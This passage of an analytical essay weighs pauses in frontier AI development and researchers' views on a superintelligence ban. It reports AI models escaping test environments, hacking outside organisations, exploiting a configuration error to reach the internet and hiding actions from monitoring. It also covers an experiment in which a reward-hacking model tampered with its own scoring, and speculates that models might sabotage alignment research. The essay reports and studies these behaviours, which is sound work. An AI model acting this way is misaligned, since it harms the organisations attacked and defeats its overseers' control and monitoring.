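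| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models' break-ins at outside organisations | Outside tests of hacking ability | Over by 31 August | New rules for testers |
| Anthropic, summer | The same | Higher-risk practice tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | Automatic monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Attack tests and repairs |
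| Anthropic, November | No incident | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety by January |

OpenAI had two reasons for its summer pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four services that OpenAI has not named. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

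OpenAI had published the framework before it built Astra, so the Critical level was the closest thing in 2026 to a trigger for a pause agreed in advance. It did not delay Astra for long. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The pause was also partial. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let projects resume one at a time as they met stricter standards. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

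That monitoring includes a small conditional pause. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. OpenAI did not apply that rule to its training programme as a whole.

### How good the evidence for resuming was

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest run after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. It also published encouraging test results for Astra. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to reach off-limits systems, while the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56 percent of the time.

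About three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October.

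These tests were better evidence than a list of new rules, because they could expose failures, and did. But they also showed how much the summer's work had missed. OpenAI had warned in August that it had not yet moved all its projects to the stricter systems, so some of the weaknesses may have been in the older ones, though this is hard to tell from outside the company.

OpenAI did not need outside approval to resume training, and announced on 23 October that it had done so three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but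 they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version therefore appears to be weak evidence about the next, and a regulator would need to test each version.

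Stopping a release is also a more limited step than stopping training. It protects the public from people who might misuse the model, but a misaligned model can do damage inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack shows.

### Whether the warnings came in time

The value of a conditional pause depends heavily on how often people see a warning before it is too late. The incidents in 2026 provided warnings, but mostly after models had broken into someone's systems, and developers were not always the first to notice. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

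That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's timeline. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

The companies' tests before release were less useful as warnings than the incidents. Anthropic later admitted that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A pause that depended on those audits would not have started. This supports Scher and colleagues' worry that no test reliably predicts danger, though the failures were small enough to recover from.

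Anthropic has also found an earlier warning sign. Models sometimes learn to get high scores by exploiting mistakes in a task instead of doing it, a behavior called reward hacking. To find out what this leads to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. None of the company's ordinary models it tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

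If reward hacking tends to come before more dangerous behaviour, a regulator could measure it during training and order training to stop if it reached a certain level. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. In February it noticed signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. During its month-long freeze in April, it found faults in more than 10 percent of its practice tasks.

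But people have to believe the warning. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate alerts as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers were under pressure because the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. A developer in a close race would probably face the same pressure on a larger scale.

Anthropic also seems to have been slow to tell the public about its own pause. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its higher-risk practice tasks for several weeks. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* described this pause as parallel to OpenAI's but seemingly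 smaller.

### A delay before any incident

Companies sometimes also pause before anything has gone wrong. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. He denied that an incident had caused the delay and said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

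Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others. It had already fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

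One of the experiments is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next one. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

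Critics had predicted that commercial interests would get in the way of a pause. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf added in a note on the article that Amodei was worried, but not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. The listing raised $81 billion on 19 November. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days later, so becoming a public company did not rule out a costly delay, though a six-week delay is only a mild test of the critics' prediction.

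The delay is also consistent with Anthropic's February policy of pausing only when it has a lead. Its behaviour in November therefore provides no evidence about what it would do if it fell behind.

### What a few weeks are worth

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and all developers stop for six weeks. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the chance falls to 19.8 percent. It falls to 18.5 percent if the rate is 50 percent a year, and to 17.4 percent if it is 70 percent, the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenarios. The pause is worthwhile because other dangers would add only about 0.01 percentage points during it, but most of the risk remains.

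The real pauses were worth less than that because each covered only part of one company's work. OpenAI also used its pauses largely to isolate and monitor its models. This helps with current systems, but people who fear superintelligence doubt that such barriers would contain it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work has time to catch up. He hoped for much more than six weeks, writing that an extra "year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Over two years, a 20 percent risk would fall to 16 percent if it fell by a tenth each year, and to 5 percent if it fell by half each year.

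So far no company has paused for anything close to a year. A company that did so alone would fall further behind its rivals than it would have a few years ago, because AI now speeds up AI research. UNN reported that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If rivals got a similar boost, they would make about as much progress in six weeks as they used to make in 12.

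### Calls to slow down together

Slowing down together would avoid that problem. During the summer, people across the industry signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for greater coordination on the speed of development. Axios described the frontier companies as joining forces to sign it, but Anthropic mentions only some of its senior leaders and many of its employees. The difference matters because an employee's signature does not bind a company.

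Anthropic said as a company that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards one. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

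He gave two reasons for urgency, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents might do. He thought misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

Anthropic adopted the first step at once, and METR began evaluating it in the autumn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would do little about misalignment, since a company could keep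 building more dangerous systems without releasing them.

The companies have made the most progress on the step that burdens them least. Evaluators can report that a company is breaking its promises, but they do not require it to promise anything in particular. Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, whose findings matter because governments can impose serious penalties. According to the technology site tbreak, Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's August announcement, calling it "the case for safety by press release".

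The second step needs government help, because some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult. Amodei now accepts that voluntary rules are not enough, since one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. His November essay calls for a law under which regulators could block a release, or even a training run, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. They would also stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would be regulated development with a conditional pause, but the essay proposes no specific thresholds.

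Mowshowitz supports the 2025 call for a prohibition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepted that careful practice solves most problems with current systems, but called Anthropic's best standards "still woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build.

### How governments responded

The American government mostly left the decisions to the companies. OpenAI told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra, but an official described this as voluntary. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could make it harder for companies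 to justify resuming training with weak evidence, but the accord is voluntary.

The United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could spread a warning quickly, which a joint pause would need, but it doesn't commit either government to stop anything.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Casar's fellow Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, Parekh (2026) noted in the technology newsletter *AI*. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

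## Why many worried researchers do not endorse a ban

Casar and Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence because people might not be able to control it. Many AI safety researchers share that fear but do not call for a ban. Some think governments would never agree to one, or would handle it badly. Others like the idea but won't sign a statement about it. Several of these researchers put the risk in or near the moderate range, so some of their reasons may not persuade someone who thinks the risk is much higher.

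### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

Soon after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, reviewed it on Twitter. He called the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from humans, "enormously important", but thought the book argued its case badly. He also rejected its proposed ban, which he thought was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments designed it badly, and distracted people from more practical work. He suggested that if governments did want a ban, they could target particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained to carry out long tasks.

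Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, read this as advice to let the companies race ahead. For that to end well, he argued, researchers would need to solve alignment with the help of AI assistants too weak to be dangerous, and progress would have to be slow enough to give them time. The most careful company would have to avoid any important mistake, and the least careful one would have to be competent too, or be stopped. Whoever owned the superintelligence would also have to use it well. Bensinger doubted that anyone could be more than 90 percent confident that all of this would happen, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. He wrote that you would stop your family from boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that even if it were the only plane out of a war zone, you would look desperately for another way out.

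MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He described the risk of takeover as high but not extremely high, with a range of 1 to 40 percent, and put his own estimate at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition. He thinks the right response is "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. These include ways to slow the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems would rapidly improve AI. He wants governments to be able to slow development later, and he does not oppose monitoring computing power.

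MacAskill is unsure whether slowing down now would help, and leans slightly towards speeding up. He argues that if the intelligence explosion starts earlier, developers will have less computing power and the explosion will be more gradual. People would also notice the danger sooner and have more time to work on aligning later systems. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress, at today's pace, into one year. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump, and says that the difference between his estimate and those of some colleagues may explain much of why he is more optimistic than they are.

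He also wrote that someone could logically believe both that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium can reduce it, but that he didn't know anyone who believed this.

Before MacAskill replied, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Bensinger that he had misread the review. Bensinger concluded that MacAskill probably agreed with most of what MIRI cares about, including that a slowdown would be good in principle, that the companies are irresponsible, and that governments should monitor computing power. He said agreement on these points was "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher.

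*I enjoyed most of IABED*, Buck Shlegeris's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of misalignment for a general audience. Shlegeris was not persuaded that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and he recommended skipping the last part, which contains the proposal for a ban. He accepted that weaker claims about the danger are the ones that should guide decisions, but said reviewers were entitled to answer the book's strongest claim because the book had put it first.

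Bensinger is right that the two sides agree about a lot, but they disagree about timing. MIRI wants governments to stop the race now, while MacAskill wants them to be able to stop it later and might prefer it to go slightly faster in the meantime.

### Does anyone with a moderate estimate think only a ban would help?

MacAskill said several other researchers shared his broad picture, including Shlegeris, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The table compares some of their estimates and positions with those of other people who take the danger seriously. The estimates are not all for the same event or the same period.

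| Person | Estimate of the risk | Position on a ban or global halt |
|---|---|---|
| Will MacAskill | 1–10% | Prefers many smaller measures and the option to slow down later |
| Paul Christiano | 22% (in 2023) | Thinks a lasting global pause would reduce risk, but does not want it to be the only option |
| Scott Alexander | Below 25% | Prefers gradual steps now and a decision later |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 7–75%, depending on political will | Has plans for strong international cooperation and for much less |
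| Joe Carlsmith | At least 10% | Supports a well-designed global halt as well as technical work |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Signed the Statement on Superintelligence |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Signed the Statement on Superintelligence |

Hinton and Bengio both support a prohibition, and both have given moderate estimates of the risk. Hinton's most recent figure, from September 2026, was still 10 percent. But Bensinger says Hinton thinks the odds of survival are about even, so perhaps only some of Hinton's estimates are moderate. Bengio's FAQ includes no newer personal estimate.

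Neither man appears to think that only a moratorium would help. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to design safer kinds of AI, which would make little sense if he thought nothing else could work. The Statement they both signed does not say that other measures are useless.

Carlsmith comes closer to endorsing a ban. When he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote that this technology has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, and he did not think its benefits justified that risk at present. He thinks the only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will do it anyway, and that the solution, in principle, is to make sure nobody does. But he thinks technical research could lower the risk, and he doesn't want to rely entirely on a very long pause.

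The journalist Kelsey Piper is another near match, though she gave no probability. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she wrote that she was unsure, both before and after reading Yudkowsky and Soares, whether alignment was possible. She would still forbid any company to build superintelligence and would work with other countries to prevent it there too.

So MacAskill's claim seems true as he worded it, at least of these people. But it sets a higher standard than a supporter of a ban has to meet. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent might think that licensing would reduce it to 15 percent and a ban to 8 percent. That person could reasonably prefer a ban without believing that only a ban would help.

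A simple calculation can also lead to the view that MacAskill had never encountered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and the risk is 95 percent, and a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the risk is 0.5 percent. The average risk is then 9.95 percent. If MacAskill's smaller measures would halve the risk if the book is wrong but do nothing if it is right, they would reduce the average only to about 9.7 percent. Almost all of the danger comes from the case where the book is right, and according to the book, only a halt would help in that case.

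Bensinger's plane has roughly this structure, because his 10 percent is the chance that a set of optimistic assumptions is wrong. Carlsmith similarly says that people who oppose a slowdown, while admitting some realistic chance that survival requires one, are in effect planning to die if it does.

MacAskill would probably reject the assumption that smaller measures do nothing if alignment is hard. He asked how anyone could be so confident that today's research would be insufficient, even with extra time and help from advanced AI. One reader asked in return how he could be confident that it would be sufficient. Neither side has to be certain, because someone who is unsure whether ordinary research will work has reason both to do it and to prepare for a halt.

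### "It will never happen"

The most common objection to a global ban is that governments won't agree to it. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander wrote that he never doubted the major powers could enforce a ban if they all wanted one, because they have managed arms control before. He wanted to know how Yudkowsky and Soares expected to persuade them. Piper also doubts that the world will give up the wealth AI researchers promise unless someone first proves that superintelligence is close and impossible to control.

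This objection seems to apply at any level of risk, since a treaty is hard to negotiate whether the danger is 10 percent or 90. But that difficulty does not by itself mean campaigners should work on something else. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a lasting ban by 1 percentage point, and the ban would halve the risk. If the risk is 20 percent, the campaign reduces it by 0.1 percentage points on average. If the same effort spent on safety research would cut the risk by a hundredth, from 20 percent to 19.8, the research would reduce it by twice as much.

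At a risk of 90 percent, the campaign is worth 0.45 points and the research 0.9, so the research is still twice as good. The choice depends on how well each approach works, not on the size of the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary research would achieve almost nothing. Someone who thinks the research would cut the risk by only a thousandth should prefer the campaign, even at a risk of 10 percent.

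Bensinger adds that calling a proposal unrealistic can make it so, because politicians are less likely to take up ideas that experts have dismissed. He suggests that people who would support a halt under certain conditions should state those conditions loudly. Carlsmith also thinks that people rely too much on the politics of the moment. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Allies mobilising 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

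Some supporters of a ban had been privately circulating their own statement, aimed at researchers with experience in technical AI safety. Many who agreed with it would not sign, and the organisers published replies to their reasons. One reason was that superintelligence is too valuable for any country to give up. The organisers replied that countries have given up valuable technologies before. For example, a government could in theory have raised a million clones of the mathematician John von Neumann to serve its national interests, but none did.

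Human cloning is a weaker precedent for a ban than it seems. Clones would have taken about twenty years to grow up, and few politicians plan that far ahead. AI companies, by contrast, already earn billions of dollars from systems that are steps towards superintelligence. Restricting AI therefore means taking away something people already have, which is harder than deciding not to start.

### Waiting for better evidence

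Alexander described himself as a "boring moderate" with good relations with AI companies. He wrote that people like him see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance that AI turns against humanity, and want to lay a foundation for responding later. For now they try to keep the companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and pay for research on how AI systems form goals. They expect to understand the threat better and have more public support when dangerous systems are closer.

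He also explained why people do not act on such odds. Experts regularly warn of disasters that are perhaps 5 or 10 percent likely and would justify changing everything, such as a collapse in human fertility or the death of most insects. Most people wait for firmer evidence. Waiting has often served them well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and a full response to that fear would have been far worse. But waiting also left the United States unprepared for COVID-19 when the virus was still confined to China.

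This reason depends on the risk being moderate, since nobody would wait calmly for more evidence if the risk were 95 percent. It also assumes the evidence will arrive in time to be useful. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than most of the other threats, partly because people may be unable to react once a superintelligence exists.

Amodei gave a version of this argument to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stronger laws earlier. He argued that legislators who wrote rules before the dangers were clear might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more transparent, and planned to base more precise rules on what people learned. By November 2026 he wanted regulators to be able to block a release or a training run, so he evidently thought people had learned enough to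 write stronger rules.

The organisers of the researchers' statement answer that people can only use a crisis well if they have prepared for it. If experts say nothing until a disaster, politicians won't know that the experts were worried or what they want. This is a good argument for speaking early, but it supports a conditional pause as much as a ban.

### What people would lose

Some researchers worry more about what a ban would do than about whether it would happen. MacAskill and Carlsmith both fear that it would put too much power in too few hands. Carlsmith adds that the harms of a badly designed halt could outweigh the gains even while the risk of misalignment is still significant. These harms, like the loss of a lead, matter more when the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent than when it is 95 percent.

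Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and belongs to the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the benefits people would miss under a ban. He noted that new technology had doubled life expectancy over two centuries, and that AI might speed up such gains. He cited forecasts from 2022 that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 0.4 to 3 percent, but added that most people wouldn't accept even a 0.3 percent chance of losing the people they love.

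One reader who shared Robinson's uncertainty about extinction still found his conclusion strange, arguing that the choice is between ending scarcity now at a high risk and ending it later at a much lower one. This is right for a temporary ban, except that it leaves out the people who would die while the ban lasts, who count heavily in Bostrom's models.

### Whether safety research needs advanced models

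MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect the most important period, when AI is roughly as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. Developers could then use large amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of systems, which would help align the one after that. They would also learn much more about what the first superintelligence would be like. A ban that stopped development before this period would prevent that work.

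Bensinger replied by summarizing MIRI's view that people working with AI systems weaker than humans would make almost no progress on alignment. In that view, somewhat stronger systems might admit that they were stuck or visibly make no progress. They might also be confidently wrong, or see that helping was not in their interest and sabotage the research.

He also denied that gradual progress makes much difference. He imagined someone who says his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. Watching the general while he is weak reveals little about what he will do once he has enough soldiers, however slowly they arrive.

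The comparison is a good objection to relying on behaviour alone. But an AI company can do things the general's master can't, such as examining the system's internals or testing thousands of copies of it. The disagreement is about how much these methods reveal, and nobody has tested them on a system that could win.

It also matters how gradual progress is. Bensinger noted that in 2018 Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea of a gradual transition, gave a 30 percent chance to a sudden one. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI progress in mathematics, which he later lost. If the transition is sudden, researchers may not have a long middle period to use.

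This reason for opposing a ban depends on how hard alignment is, and only indirectly on the size of the risk. If two people both put the risk at 20 percent, one can accept it while the other rejects it. Carlsmith, like MacAskill, wants AI systems to help with alignment, but he wants this to happen during a slowdown.

### Objections to the wording

Some people object to a particular statement more than to the idea behind it. Dean Ball, who worried that existing research could not go on under an "until proven safe" rule, said he would have stayed silent if the Statement on Superintelligence had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement and had assumed that its conditions for lifting the ban were there to win over people like Ball.

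Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered that campaigners can call for a rule before anyone has defined its terms. He said people rightly wanted to ban child labour before they had settled who counted as a child or what counted as labour, and legislators worked out the details once there was political will. Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice than a ban on superintelligence.

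Ball has the stronger argument here. Legislators could recognise most child labour, so the disputes were about borderline cases. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so even the central case is unclear. That is a reason to write the law carefully, but it doesn't explain why experts should stay silent until such a law exists. Alexander prefers gradual steps, but he defended the Statement as a way for people to discover that others share their concern.

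Other people think the Statement asks for too little. One signatory wanted the prohibition to cover AI that merely matches humans, because developers could turn it into a superintelligence by running it faster or making many copies. MacAskill's idea of banning only certain kinds of AI might partly address this worry, if the banned kinds were the ones most likely to lead to superintelligence.

The organisers of the researchers' statement faced similar complaints. Some people would not support a "permanent" ban, although the statement did not use that word, and others wanted a clear way to lift it. The organisers answered that any ban can end once scientists and the public agree that it should, and that they wanted one about as hard to overturn as the bans on cloning or on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They conceded that this might delay superintelligence longer than necessary,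 as has happened with nuclear power. But one organiser argued in a footnote that the delay would have to be very long before avoiding it justified even 1 percent more risk of extinction.

How long a ban is justified depends on whose interests count. The answer is about 12 years in the earlier example, which considers only the survival of civilisation, but about six months in Bostrom's simple model. The wording of the exit clause may decide whether the ban is worth having for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, but it hardly matters yet for someone who puts it at 95 percent.

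### What it costs to speak

MacAskill also thinks that campaigning for a ban can harm other safety work. He described a conversation with a person who took AI takeover seriously and was rich enough to double the world's charitable spending on AI safety. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, thought this would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill blamed a Time magazine article by Yudkowsky. He also worries that people will give up if they believe only a decades-long ban can save them.

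Mowshowitz signed the Statement but gives this concern some support. He thinks the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause did damage, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. The organisers of the researchers' statement do not think that staying silent now saves political capital for later. They say that well-funded opponents are already confusing the public, and that experts who wait for a better moment may miss it.

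One story about a donor is weak evidence, and MacAskill is unsure whether the book did more good than harm. Demands for a ban could also have the opposite effect and make licensing look moderate. These worries apply at any level of risk, but they matter less when the estimated risk is high, because the smaller measures a campaign might endanger would then achieve less.

People who work at AI companies face greater personal risks if they endorse a ban. Tegmark said he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement and that none did. An employee of one top company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

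Tegmark divides the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who don't want a race at all. He says the first group often calls superintelligence inevitable. Amodei fits the description in that respect, since his *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable." But MacAskill and Carlsmith fit neither group well, because they want governments to be able to restrain AI companies and don't want a permanent halt.

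A small poll on an online forum for effective altruists also suggests that many people hold views between a permanent ban and speeding up AI. Of 39 respondents, 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build AI as capable as humans, 26 percent wanted a pause now, and 21 percent wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was crossed. Another 31 percent preferred other regulation, and only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The sample was tiny, and one reader pointed out that none of the movement's large donors or main organisations had taken part.

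Working for a company does not always keep people quiet. Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, he needs its approval only for public writing about his own work there, so he can speak freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he is not speaking for the company. He has written that no company, including Anthropic, should be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He still joined because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and because he can help decide how its models should behave. He acknowledges that his salary, shares and colleagues could distort his judgement, and that informal pressure could affect what he says.

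This kind of pressure is not an argument against a ban at any level of risk, but it affects how much can be inferred from a missing signature. Tegmark offered to add employees' names only after 5 or 10 of their colleagues, or however many they chose, had also agreed to sign. The organisers of the researchers' statement made a similar offer and compared the situation to a stag hunt. Someone who accepted such an offer would have been waiting for others to sign, while someone who declined would probably object to the ban itself or to its wording.
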